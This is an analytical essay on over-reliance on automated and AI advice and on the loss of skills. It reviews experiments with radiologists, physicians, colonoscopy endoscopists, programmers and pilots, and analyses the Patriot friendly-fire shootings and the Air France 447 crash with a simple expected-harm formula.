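Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. All the radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so the experiment didn't measure how many of those mammograms they would have misjudged without one.

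*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in how to use language models and judge their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary medical sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

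Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The flawed set was sound in three of its six cases, so the effect on the other three was probably larger than the average. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that about 70 percent of the participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

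The course evidently did not make the doctors immune to the chatbot's errors. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors with an occasionally wrong chatbot do better or worse than doctors with only a textbook.

### Professionals who ignore good advice

Other experiments have found that people defer too little to automated advice. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked people to forecast things such as how well business students would do. Participants could tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's, in most experiments their own. Those who had first watched the model forecast and make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

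Their result fits the chatbot experiments better than it first seems, because participants in most of those experiments never learned that the AI had been wrong. People rejected wrong advice twice as often when Shaw and Nave told them after each puzzle whether they had answered correctly. But seeing a failure doesn't always have this effect. In a 2016 experiment, Paul Robinette and colleagues released smoke that set off an alarm, and a robot guided 26 people through the building. All 26 followed the robot, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

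*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients, with and without an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not make them more accurate on average. They shifted their own estimates towards the AI's, but not as far as its accuracy warranted. Their diagnoses improved when the AI gave a disease a very high or very low probability, and got worse when the probability was in the middle.

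An average effect of zero can result from large effects in opposite directions. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* describes a later analysis of the same experiment, which found that the AI made some radiologists more accurate and others less accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues found a second mistake, which makes it harder to say how much radiologists should defer to the AI. The radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has pneumonia. A shadow on the X-ray raises the odds to 3 to 1. The patient's history makes pneumonia five times less likely, so the odds drop to 3 to 5 and she decides against it. Then an AI that has seen only the X-ray gives odds of 3 to 1. That estimate is based on the same shadow, so it should change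 nothing. If she treats it as new evidence, she triples the odds again to 9 to 5 and diagnoses pneumonia.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model of correlation neglect, the failure to notice that the AI's evidence overlaps with one's own. In the model, a person's decision depends on her own evidence, the AI's evidence, how much the two overlap, how much of the overlap she notices, and how much weight she gives the AI. If she gives the AI full weight, doesn't notice the overlap, and already has more than half of the AI's evidence, a more capable AI can make her less accurate.

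In this model, distrust of the AI can protect people. Kong and colleagues fitted the model to existing data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. These people gave the AI only about 28 percent of the weight its evidence deserved. If the radiologist did the same, the AI's report would multiply her odds by 3 to the power of 0.285, or about 1.37, instead of by 3. Her odds would end at about 0.8 to 1, so she would correctly stay with her decision.

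For the people in the data, though, distrust was mostly harmful. AI help raised their accuracy by 21 points, but GPT-4o alone would have been more accurate than the people it was helping. Giving its advice the right weight would have raised their accuracy by about 2.6 points more. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) presents the failure to notice overlap as a key finding, but it is mainly a result of the mathematics. The AI's evidence overlapped so little with people's that Kong and colleagues could not estimate precisely how much of the overlap people noticed. The X-ray experiment with radiologists is better evidence that people make this mistake.

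Combining people with AI has had disappointing results in other fields too. MIT Sloan describes a large review in which Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that human–AI combinations often did worse on decision-making tasks than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. People with AI help still did better on average than people without it, so the review doesn't support taking the AI away.

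Hospital doctors dismiss much of the automated advice they receive. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of software that warns about unsafe prescriptions and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of its alerts. Many of these overrides were justified, because the software warned about trivial risks as well as serious ones. But a doctor who is used to pointless warnings may also dismiss a real one, which is the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley described. She is then checking the software's advice as little as the pharmacist who obeys it.

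### What the participants stood to lose

Most of these experiments involved neither real patients nor a serious penalty for getting things wrong.

| Experiment | Participants | What a wrong answer cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | volunteers, not pilots | nothing |
| Victor and colleagues | drivers | a collision on a test track |
| Dratsch and colleagues | radiologists | nothing |
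| Shaw and Nave | lay people | nothing, or 20 cents and a lottery ticket |
| Pakistan trial | doctors | nothing, as the cases were fictitious |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | lay people | nothing, or a small sum |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | lay people | part of a small bonus |
| Agarwal and colleagues | radiologists | some pay, but past patients were not at risk |

A doctor whose patient might die would presumably try harder than a study participant with 20 cents at stake, but she may also be in the tenth hour of her shift. The protocol of the Pakistan trial, *Trust or Verify?*, mentions extended shifts among the reasons doctors might accept AI advice uncritically, but 75 minutes with six written cases can't reproduce a long shift. Shaw and Nave did test time pressure, by giving some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit made them less accurate but did not reliably change how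 well they told right advice from wrong.

High stakes don't always keep people alert. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's distraction and also faulted Uber for lacking an adequate way to deal with complacency among its drivers. In 2023, a judge fined New York lawyers who had submitted a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had made up.

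Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, looked for a trend in over-reliance on AI. They had three language models label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and counted a report as over-reliance only if all three agreed. The number of these incidents has grown as AI has spread, but we would expect that even if each user were as careful as before, because there are many more users. We also can't learn from a collection of failures how often checking works, because nobody files a report when a lawyer looks up a citation, finds that it's fake and deletes it.

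### When people defer too much and when too little

People seem to rely much less on AI advice when they already have an answer of their own. Participants in the puzzle experiments could ask the chatbot before thinking about the problem, and most adopted its answer. Kong and colleagues model someone who forms a tentative answer first and then decides whether to revise it, and the people in their data gave the AI too little weight. Capraro told IBM that people who get advice from another person usually move only part of the way towards it, whereas his participants seemed to hand the whole judgment to the AI. These experiments differ in many other ways, so the timing of the advice is a plausible explanation that still needs to be tested directly.

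Confidence also affects whether AI advice helps. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI help improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident. An unsure person gains from deferring to a good AI but has little protection when it is wrong. The least experienced radiologists, whom a hospital would most like an AI to help, did worst with wrong suggestions in Dratsch's study.

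People are likely to defer too much to an automated system when it has been right for a long time, when they have other work to do, and when they don't find out about its errors, but they are likely to defer too little when they have seen it fail or when most of its warnings are pointless. A hospital ward could easily have both problems, with staff who ignore infusion pump alarms and accept everything from the software that reads scans. Telling them to trust machines less would make them more likely to ignore the alarms.

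The first half of premise 2 therefore needs narrowing. There is good evidence that many people, including trained doctors, accept wrong advice they could have rejected. There is less evidence that their checking declines "as time goes on". The Pakistan trial lasted 75 minutes per doctor and Shaw and Nave's participants solved seven puzzles, so those experiments measured how much people defer at the start. The studies of pilots' tasks and automated driving do suggest that attention fades after a system has worked reliably for a while, but only over minutes or hours. A radiologist may use the same software for ten years, and by then she may have lost some of the skill needed to check it.

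## Whether people lose the skills to take over

Suppose the radiologist's software goes down one morning and she misses a tumour. She may have lost the skill of reading such scans, or never learned it because she trained with the software. Or she may still have the skill but have got used to looking less carefully, in which case she could recover within days. The second half of premise 2 is that people lose the ability to work without a system, and one missed tumour isn't enough to establish whether that has happened.

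### Telling a lost skill from a bad week

Deskilling, never-skilling and a temporary dip in performance look the same on the day people lose access to AI. They differ in whether people had the skill before they relied on AI and whether their performance recovers without it.

| | Unaided skill before AI | Just after the AI goes | After some weeks without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | good | poor | still poor without retraining |
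| Never-skilling | not yet learned | poor | still poor without training |
| Temporary dip | good | poor | good |

To show deskilling, researchers would have to test people before they start using AI and again, without it, after a long period of use. They would also need a similar group that never used AI, because patients and working conditions change in the meantime. Never-skilling leaves no earlier skill to measure, so the best evidence would come from randomly assigning trainees to learn with or without AI, then testing them all without it months later. To identify a temporary dip, researchers have to keep testing people after the AI is removed. Many experiments include only one test, right after the AI is removed, so they can't distinguish between deskilling, never-skilling and a temporary dip.

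### Colonoscopy in Poland

The most direct evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy. A doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyses the video and marks anything suspicious on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later.

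*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI software for colonoscopies. The centres were in a trial that had the software on for some days and off for others, and the researchers looked at the days without it. The 19 endoscopists (doctors who do these examinations) had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the software arrived and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

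If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed an adenoma in about one patient in 17 that they would have caught a few months earlier. The second group was slightly younger and included more men, but adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. A bigger problem is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The doctors may also have been more rushed, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss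 of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

On days when the software was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of 734 patients, still fewer than the 28.4 percent they found before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 points, so with the same patients and equally attentive doctors we would expect about 36 percent with AI. Perhaps something unrelated to AI, such as the change in patients, lowered detection throughout the second period. Or perhaps the doctors looked less carefully once they were used to the software, whether it was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They add that some of AI's apparent benefit in the trials may come from doctors doing worse than usual on the days without it.

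The fall was also very uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent for the five women endoscopists and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent for the 14 men. The five women therefore account for roughly two thirds of the overall drop, and something particular to their clinics could easily shift an average over so few people. The number of advanced adenomas found, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. These are so rare that a change of nearly half in either direction could have gone undetected, but there is no sign that the doctors missed more of them.

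Doctors with nearly three decades of practice are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like within three months, particularly since they still worked without AI about half the time. It is more likely that their attention changed. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping. If this habit carries over to colonoscopies without AI, it is complacency of the kind Parasuraman found in the flight simulator, and the doctors' skill may be intact.

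### Colonoscopy in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) got a more reassuring result in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement isn't between rival camps. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. Seven were relatively inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study began. The researchers counted how often each doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

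The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they used AI, but they probably kept none of that gain when they stopped. Their rate was then 36.3 percent, but the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start had done 299 of the 678 colonoscopies in the first phase and did only 56 of the 476 in the last. If all seven had gone back to their original rates, the group's rate in the last phase would still have been 35.8 percent. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. It was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards.

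| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| When "after" was | days without AI, while AI was in use on other days | once AI had gone altogether |
| What counted | at least one adenoma of any size | at least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Result without AI | 28.4% to 22.4% | experienced 28.3% to 27.2%, inexperienced 31.9% to 36.3% |

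### Why the two results might differ

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, so any habit of looking less hard had no time to fade, while the Norwegian doctors worked without AI for the whole last phase. A temporary dip in detection after losing AI would fit both results. Suppose an experienced Norwegian doctor's polyp detection rate fell by six percentage points, as in Poland, for her first 20 colonoscopies without AI and then recovered. Experienced doctors averaged 174 colonoscopies in that phase, so the dip would lower her overall rate by only 0.7 points, too little to notice.

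The experienced Norwegian doctors also seem not to have relied on the software much, so removing it was unlikely to make them worse. They detected no more polyps with it than without it, and some endoscopists in the study found its sound signal disturbing.

The size of the adenomas counted could matter too. If the Polish doctors mostly missed very small adenomas, a Norwegian count that starts at 5 millimetres would not show the same lapse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which AI helped most with adenomas of 5 millimetres or less, so these may be the ones doctors stop looking for themselves.

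The two results are less contradictory than they look, because a real fall of three or four points would be compatible with both. Pedersen and colleagues' estimate for experienced doctors has a margin of error that runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The smallest fall within the Polish study's margin is 1.6 points.

Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never got AI, so neither can separate the effect of AI from whatever else changed over the same months. This matters most for the inexperienced Norwegian doctors. Their colonoscopies in the first and last phases were on average 17 months apart, and doctors at that stage might be expected to improve in that time. They ended up where they began, which could mean that AI did no harm or that it prevented some of the progress they would otherwise have made. Neither study followed anyone through years of daily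 use. Over three years, Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI held steady, but Pedersen and colleagues warn that doctors may improve for other reasons over such a long period. Sánchez concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

### Which flying skills fade

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues published an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

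Casner and colleagues didn't test the pilots before they got used to automation, so the experiment can't show how much skill each had lost or how long it took. Lack of practice may not be the whole explanation, since pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on the mental tasks. But a 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that people in other fields also kept physical skills better than mental ones when they stopped practising.

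The distinction weakens the hope that experience will protect people who use AI. When automation hands control back in flight, as it did on Air France 447 in 2009, the crew has to understand what has gone wrong before manual flying skill is of much use. And AI systems mostly take over mental work. An endoscopist who uses detection software still steers the camera herself, so we should expect her to keep that skill, but she shares the task of spotting adenomas with the software.

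### Skills that people never learn

Someone who has never learned a skill cannot take over if the AI fails. Experiments on learning are better designed, because researchers can assign learners at random. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

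The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percent of the total marks (Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17 percent). This gap between the group averages was about three quarters of the typical spread of scores within a group (a standardised effect of 0.74). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill programmers need to check AI-written code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the task and had to fix them alone.

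How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Seven programmers who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 percent on the quiz, close to the average of those who had no AI. Four who had the AI write everything averaged 39 percent. Four who kept asking the AI to find and fix their errors did worst, averaging 24 percent, and took 31 minutes, longer than any other group of AI users. The groups were tiny and the programmers chose their own methods, so those who were keener to learn may simply have asked better questions.

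The experiment shows that people learned less in one session. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study, acknowledges that a quiz taken so soon after the task may not predict long-term skill. A programmer who learned little about Trio in that session can still learn it later. The result would amount to never-skilling only if most of her working days went the same way, which is plausible because the temptation to use AI is strong. In an early trial run of the study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next trial run, after stricter warnings, about a quarter still did.

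Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in secondary-school pupils, who did worse in mathematics without help after practising with GPT-4. A version of the chatbot designed to guide pupils instead of giving them answers reduced the harm. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on junior doctors over a whole residency. The closest evidence comes from the inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists, but they had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before they first used the software.

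### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the shortest exposure to AI to have produced a measurable effect. It covers three online experiments, each lasting about 13 to 15 minutes, with 1,222 participants in total. Participants worked through a series of fraction problems or reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more questions to answer alone. Participants could skip questions without penalty.

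| Experiment | Right without AI, after using it | Right, never had it | Standardised difference | Skipped (AI group / others) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 0.20 | 10% / 7% |
| 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 0.42 | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded participants who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with AI could meet that requirement by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check together removed 43 of the 163 participants without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the weakest people stayed in the AI group but were removed from the other. For the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer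 statistically significant.

An effect of 6 points after a quarter of an hour matters, but it can't be deskilling in the ordinary sense, because adults don't forget fractions that quickly. The people without AI had just practised on eleven similar problems, which many of the others had handed to the chatbot, so part of the gap is missed practice. Motivation may explain another part. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds makes working one out by hand feel slow. People who said they had mainly used the AI to get answers did worst, with 65 percent right, while those who had asked for hints got 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. But as with the programmers, participants chose how to use it.

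Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts even an hour. The participants also had nothing to lose by skipping, so the worry for high-stakes work is more indirect. A trainee who gives up on hard cases a little sooner each time gets less practice and could be a much weaker doctor after five years. This fear is reasonable, but nobody has yet followed a trainee for that long to test it.

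The evidence that people lose the ability to work without AI is fairly good for learners, at least over a single session, but weak for experts. A lapse of attention explains the evidence on experts about as well as a loss of skill does. If attention is the problem, it still endangers patients, but it may pass within days, and retraining courses would be a waste of the hospital's money.

### Does it matter if the tool always works?

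Many people would reply that losing a skill doesn't matter if a machine has taken over the job. Few people can work out a square root by hand now, and they are no worse off for it. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre after the Polish study summed up this view as "who cares if more cancer is identified".

The reply mixes two claims that a little algebra can separate. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the tool is missing or fails. Let *L* be the extra harm in such a case because the person has lost the skill, and *G* the benefit in each case where the tool works. On average, the lost skill adds *q* × *L* of harm per case, and the tool adds (1 − *q*) × *G* of benefit.

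If (1 − *q*) × *G* is greater than *q* × *L*, people are better off with the tool and without the skill than they were before. The loss of the skill is then worth accepting, but it may still be harmful, because they might have been able to have the tool and keep the skill as well. The loss is harmless only if the skill has no other use and *q* × *L* is close to zero, which can happen because the tool almost never fails, or because its failures are obvious and the task can wait or go to somebody else.

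Mental arithmetic passes this test for most adults but not for children, and Liu and colleagues make this point about their own fraction problems. A pupil who can't handle fractions will have trouble with algebra, and a calculator won't help her understand it. Similarly, an experienced programmer can probably forget how to write a sorting routine without harm, but a beginner who never writes one may not learn to recognise a broken one.

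For endoscopy, we can apply the formula roughly by using the detection rate as a stand-in for benefit to patients. Here *q* is the share of colonoscopies done without AI, and *L* is the Polish fall of 6 points, taken at face value. If AI adds 8.1 points to what doctors could do before they had it, patients are better off overall unless the AI is off in more than 57 percent of colonoscopies (8.1 divided by 14.1). But if Budzyń and colleagues are right that doctors in the trials were already doing worse than usual when working without AI, and if that drop was also 6 points, the true gain is only 2.1 points. Patients are then worse off once the AI is off in more than 26 percent of colonoscopies. In the second period at the Polish centres it was off in 47 percent, which is between the two thresholds.

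A clinic that always uses the software is therefore better off than one that uses it every other day, provided the gain is real. If the software breaks down, the clinic will usually notice and can postpone a routine colonoscopy until next week. The objection is fairly strong here, but it assumes that doctors find more cancer with AI. The Polish doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. The most important thing to find out is whether this happened because the patients were different or because the doctors had changed, and a trial that compares doctors only on alternate days can't settle that.

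In flying, *q* is tiny and *L* can be enormous. Suppose, with invented figures, that the automation hands over unexpectedly on one flight in 10,000, and that faded skills raise the chance of a crash after such a handover from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. That adds about one crash in every 11 million flights. Automation very likely prevents more crashes than this, which would make it worth having. But the lost skill still does harm, because the extra crash would kill a planeload of people whom a crew in better practice might have saved.

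Pilots can safely lose some flying skills. Long-haul crews once navigated by the stars, and passengers were no worse off when pilots stopped learning how, because modern airliners have several other ways to determine their position. But pilots still need to be able to recognise a failed instrument, which those in Casner's simulator had trouble doing. A crew may have to do this within a minute, with nobody else to ask and no way to postpone the flight.

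## When dependence makes a setting hazardous

Losing a skill is only sometimes dangerous, so premise 3 claims only that dependence makes a setting more dangerous under certain conditions. A short formula helps identify these conditions, and we can test them on four well-documented failures.

### A formula for harm

For a wrong decision to hurt someone, a person or a system has to make an error, everyone has to miss it, and attempts to put it right have to fail. Multiplying the chances of these three events by the severity of the result gives the expected harm per decision:

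*expected harm = error rate × chance the error goes unnoticed × chance that recovery fails × severity*

Each chance applies only to the cases left from the previous step, so the third factor is the share of unnoticed errors that nobody recovers from. The formula leaves out errors that people notice but can't stop, which matter more in a cockpit than in an office.

In this invented example, a hospital's staff work out drug doses by hand and get 5 percent wrong. Colleagues miss 20 percent of the wrong doses. Staff usually spot the patient's reaction and treat it, so only 10 percent of the missed errors end in harm. The hospital then buys a program that gets 0.5 percent of doses wrong. Its mistakes look plausible and staff check less, so 80 percent go unnoticed. Staff who no longer work out doses are also slower to suspect the dose when a patient gets worse, so half of the missed errors end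 in harm.

| Per 100,000 doses | By hand | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses | 5,000 | 500 |
| Wrong doses that nobody notices in time | 1,000 | 400 |
| Patients harmed | 100 | 200 |

Errors fall tenfold and harm doubles. A hospital that counted only the wrong doses would report a great success.

With slightly different numbers, the program really is a success:

| Program's error rate | Errors unnoticed | Recovery fails | Patients harmed per 100,000 doses |
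|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80% | 50% | 200 |
| 0.5% | 80% | 10% | 40 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 50% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 50% | 40 |

If the hospital keeps either safeguard at its old level, the program harms fewer patients than the staff did. A tenfold fall in errors lowers harm as long as the product of the other two chances rises less than tenfold. In the first example, that product rose twentyfold, from 2 percent to 40 percent.

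The loss of safeguards can do only so much harm, because neither chance can exceed 100 percent. Even if nobody ever noticed or recovered from the program's errors, an error rate of 0.1 percent would harm 100 patients, the same number as before. A program with a lower error rate would be safer than the staff, however much skill they lost, unless its errors were more severe. If each error did ten times as much damage as a human one, the rate would have to be below 0.01 percent, which is too low for an ordinary trial to confirm.

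### Five conditions

Several things can push up the last three factors of the formula. Five of them are common enough to look for in any setting:

1. *Errors are hard to notice.* The output looks the same whether it is right or wrong, or the people who see it have stopped checking.
2. *Action is fast or irreversible.* Nobody has time to notice the error, or noticing it doesn't help because the damage is permanent.
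3. *No fallback works.* The people who should take over lack the skill, the information or the equipment.
4. *The people affected can't contest the decision.* They are often the first to know that it is wrong, and sometimes the only ones.
5. *The system repeats one error at scale.* A thousand clerks make a thousand different mistakes, but a program can make the same one a thousand times.

The fifth condition needs some explanation, because repetition alone doesn't change the expected harm per decision. If the clerks and the program have the same error rate, they wrong the same number of people on average. Scale can still increase the total harm, because automated decisions are cheap and an institution may make many more of them. A large number of errors can also overwhelm whoever is supposed to correct them. A tribunal that can hear 100 appeals a month will not keep up with 5,000, so recovery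 fails more often. On the other hand, once somebody finds a repeated error, it is easier to fix than a thousand separate ones.

Dependence acts mainly through the third condition and over-reliance mainly through the first. The cases below include both.

### Patriot missiles in Iraq

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects in the sky by radar and classifies them with software. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews fired on two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

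The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the UK inquiry's report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply and fired.

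The software's criteria for such a missile were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq had. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider air picture and had not loaded the codes for a second way of identifying friendly aircraft. They had followed the rules of engagement, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

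On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army's follow-up study of its Patriot crews, describes in *Patriot Wars* how it happened. After the first shooting, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. But he had forgotten or didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode, and a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor detected the F/A-18 in the area where the ballistic missile was supposed to be.

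Commanders added a human check after the first deaths, but it failed within two weeks because the person using it misunderstood what the machine would do next. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) says that people kept the final decision to fire in both shootings. By Hawley's account, this was only formally true of the second.

Patriot rarely launched at friendly aircraft, but they were still two of the 11 targets that American units fired on, or 18 percent. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas Patriot was defending. Two wrong launches in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, and the rate per radar observation was even lower, because the radars must have observed many aircraft more than once. When friendly aircraft outnumber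 enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even very rare mistakes make up a large share of the launches.

Automation was only part of the cause. The Board found that the identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that Patriot batteries had weak links to other air-defence systems. It also thought that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reported that tests had shown that the software tended to misclassify aircraft, but that training had not covered this. According to an Army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had become less skilled at keeping track of the whole air picture because their training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years. The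 briefing is therefore weak evidence that automation itself had eroded the skill.

All five conditions were present to some extent. The false symbol looked like a true one, a launch was hard to take back, and the battery's crew lacked the information they needed to overrule the software. The Tornado's crew could contest the decision only through an automatic reply, and the equipment that sent it wasn't working. Other batteries used the same system, although only two shootings resulted.

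But Patriot also engaged all nine missiles, and none caused any damage. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this rule impractical against ballistic missiles because there is often too little time to ask, but luckily no more came after it was imposed.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The hazard in this case was that the automation stopped when the pilots weren't ready to take over, not that it gave them bad advice.

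Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot switched off and alarms sounded, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The pilots put the aircraft into a climb, and it stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the water about four and a half minutes after the tubes iced up.

In its final report, published in 2012, the French accident investigation bureau found that the crew never identified the stall, although a warning had sounded continuously for almost a minute. The warning then became misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed was too low for the computer to treat as valid and could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Air France had never trained the two co-pilots to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, so this was closer to never-skilling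 than to deskilling.

The crew noticed the failure at once, so the simple formula would wrongly count it as harmless. A fuller version allows for errors that people notice but can't handle:

*expected harm = error rate × (u × r₁ + (1 − u) × r₂) × severity*

Here *u* is the chance that the error goes unnoticed, *r₁* is the chance that recovery fails when nobody has noticed, and *r₂* is the chance that it fails when somebody has. The simple formula sets *r₂* to zero. Over the Atlantic, *u* was close to zero for the loss of the autopilot, so the risk depended mainly on *r₂*. *r₂* can't have been close to 100 percent, because other crews had lost their speed readings in a similar way and landed safely. But it was much higher than it needed to be, because better training and clearer cockpit indications of what was wrong could have lowered it.

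Investigators and courts have disagreed about who was to blame. To Vima's *Ένοχες για ανθρωποκτονία Airbus και Air France 17 χρόνια μετά* (2026) reports that the 2012 investigators found the crew had stalled the aircraft by mishandling the sensor problem, while prosecutors focused on poor training and a failure to follow up earlier incidents. In 2023, a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter because it could not establish that their mistakes had caused the crash.

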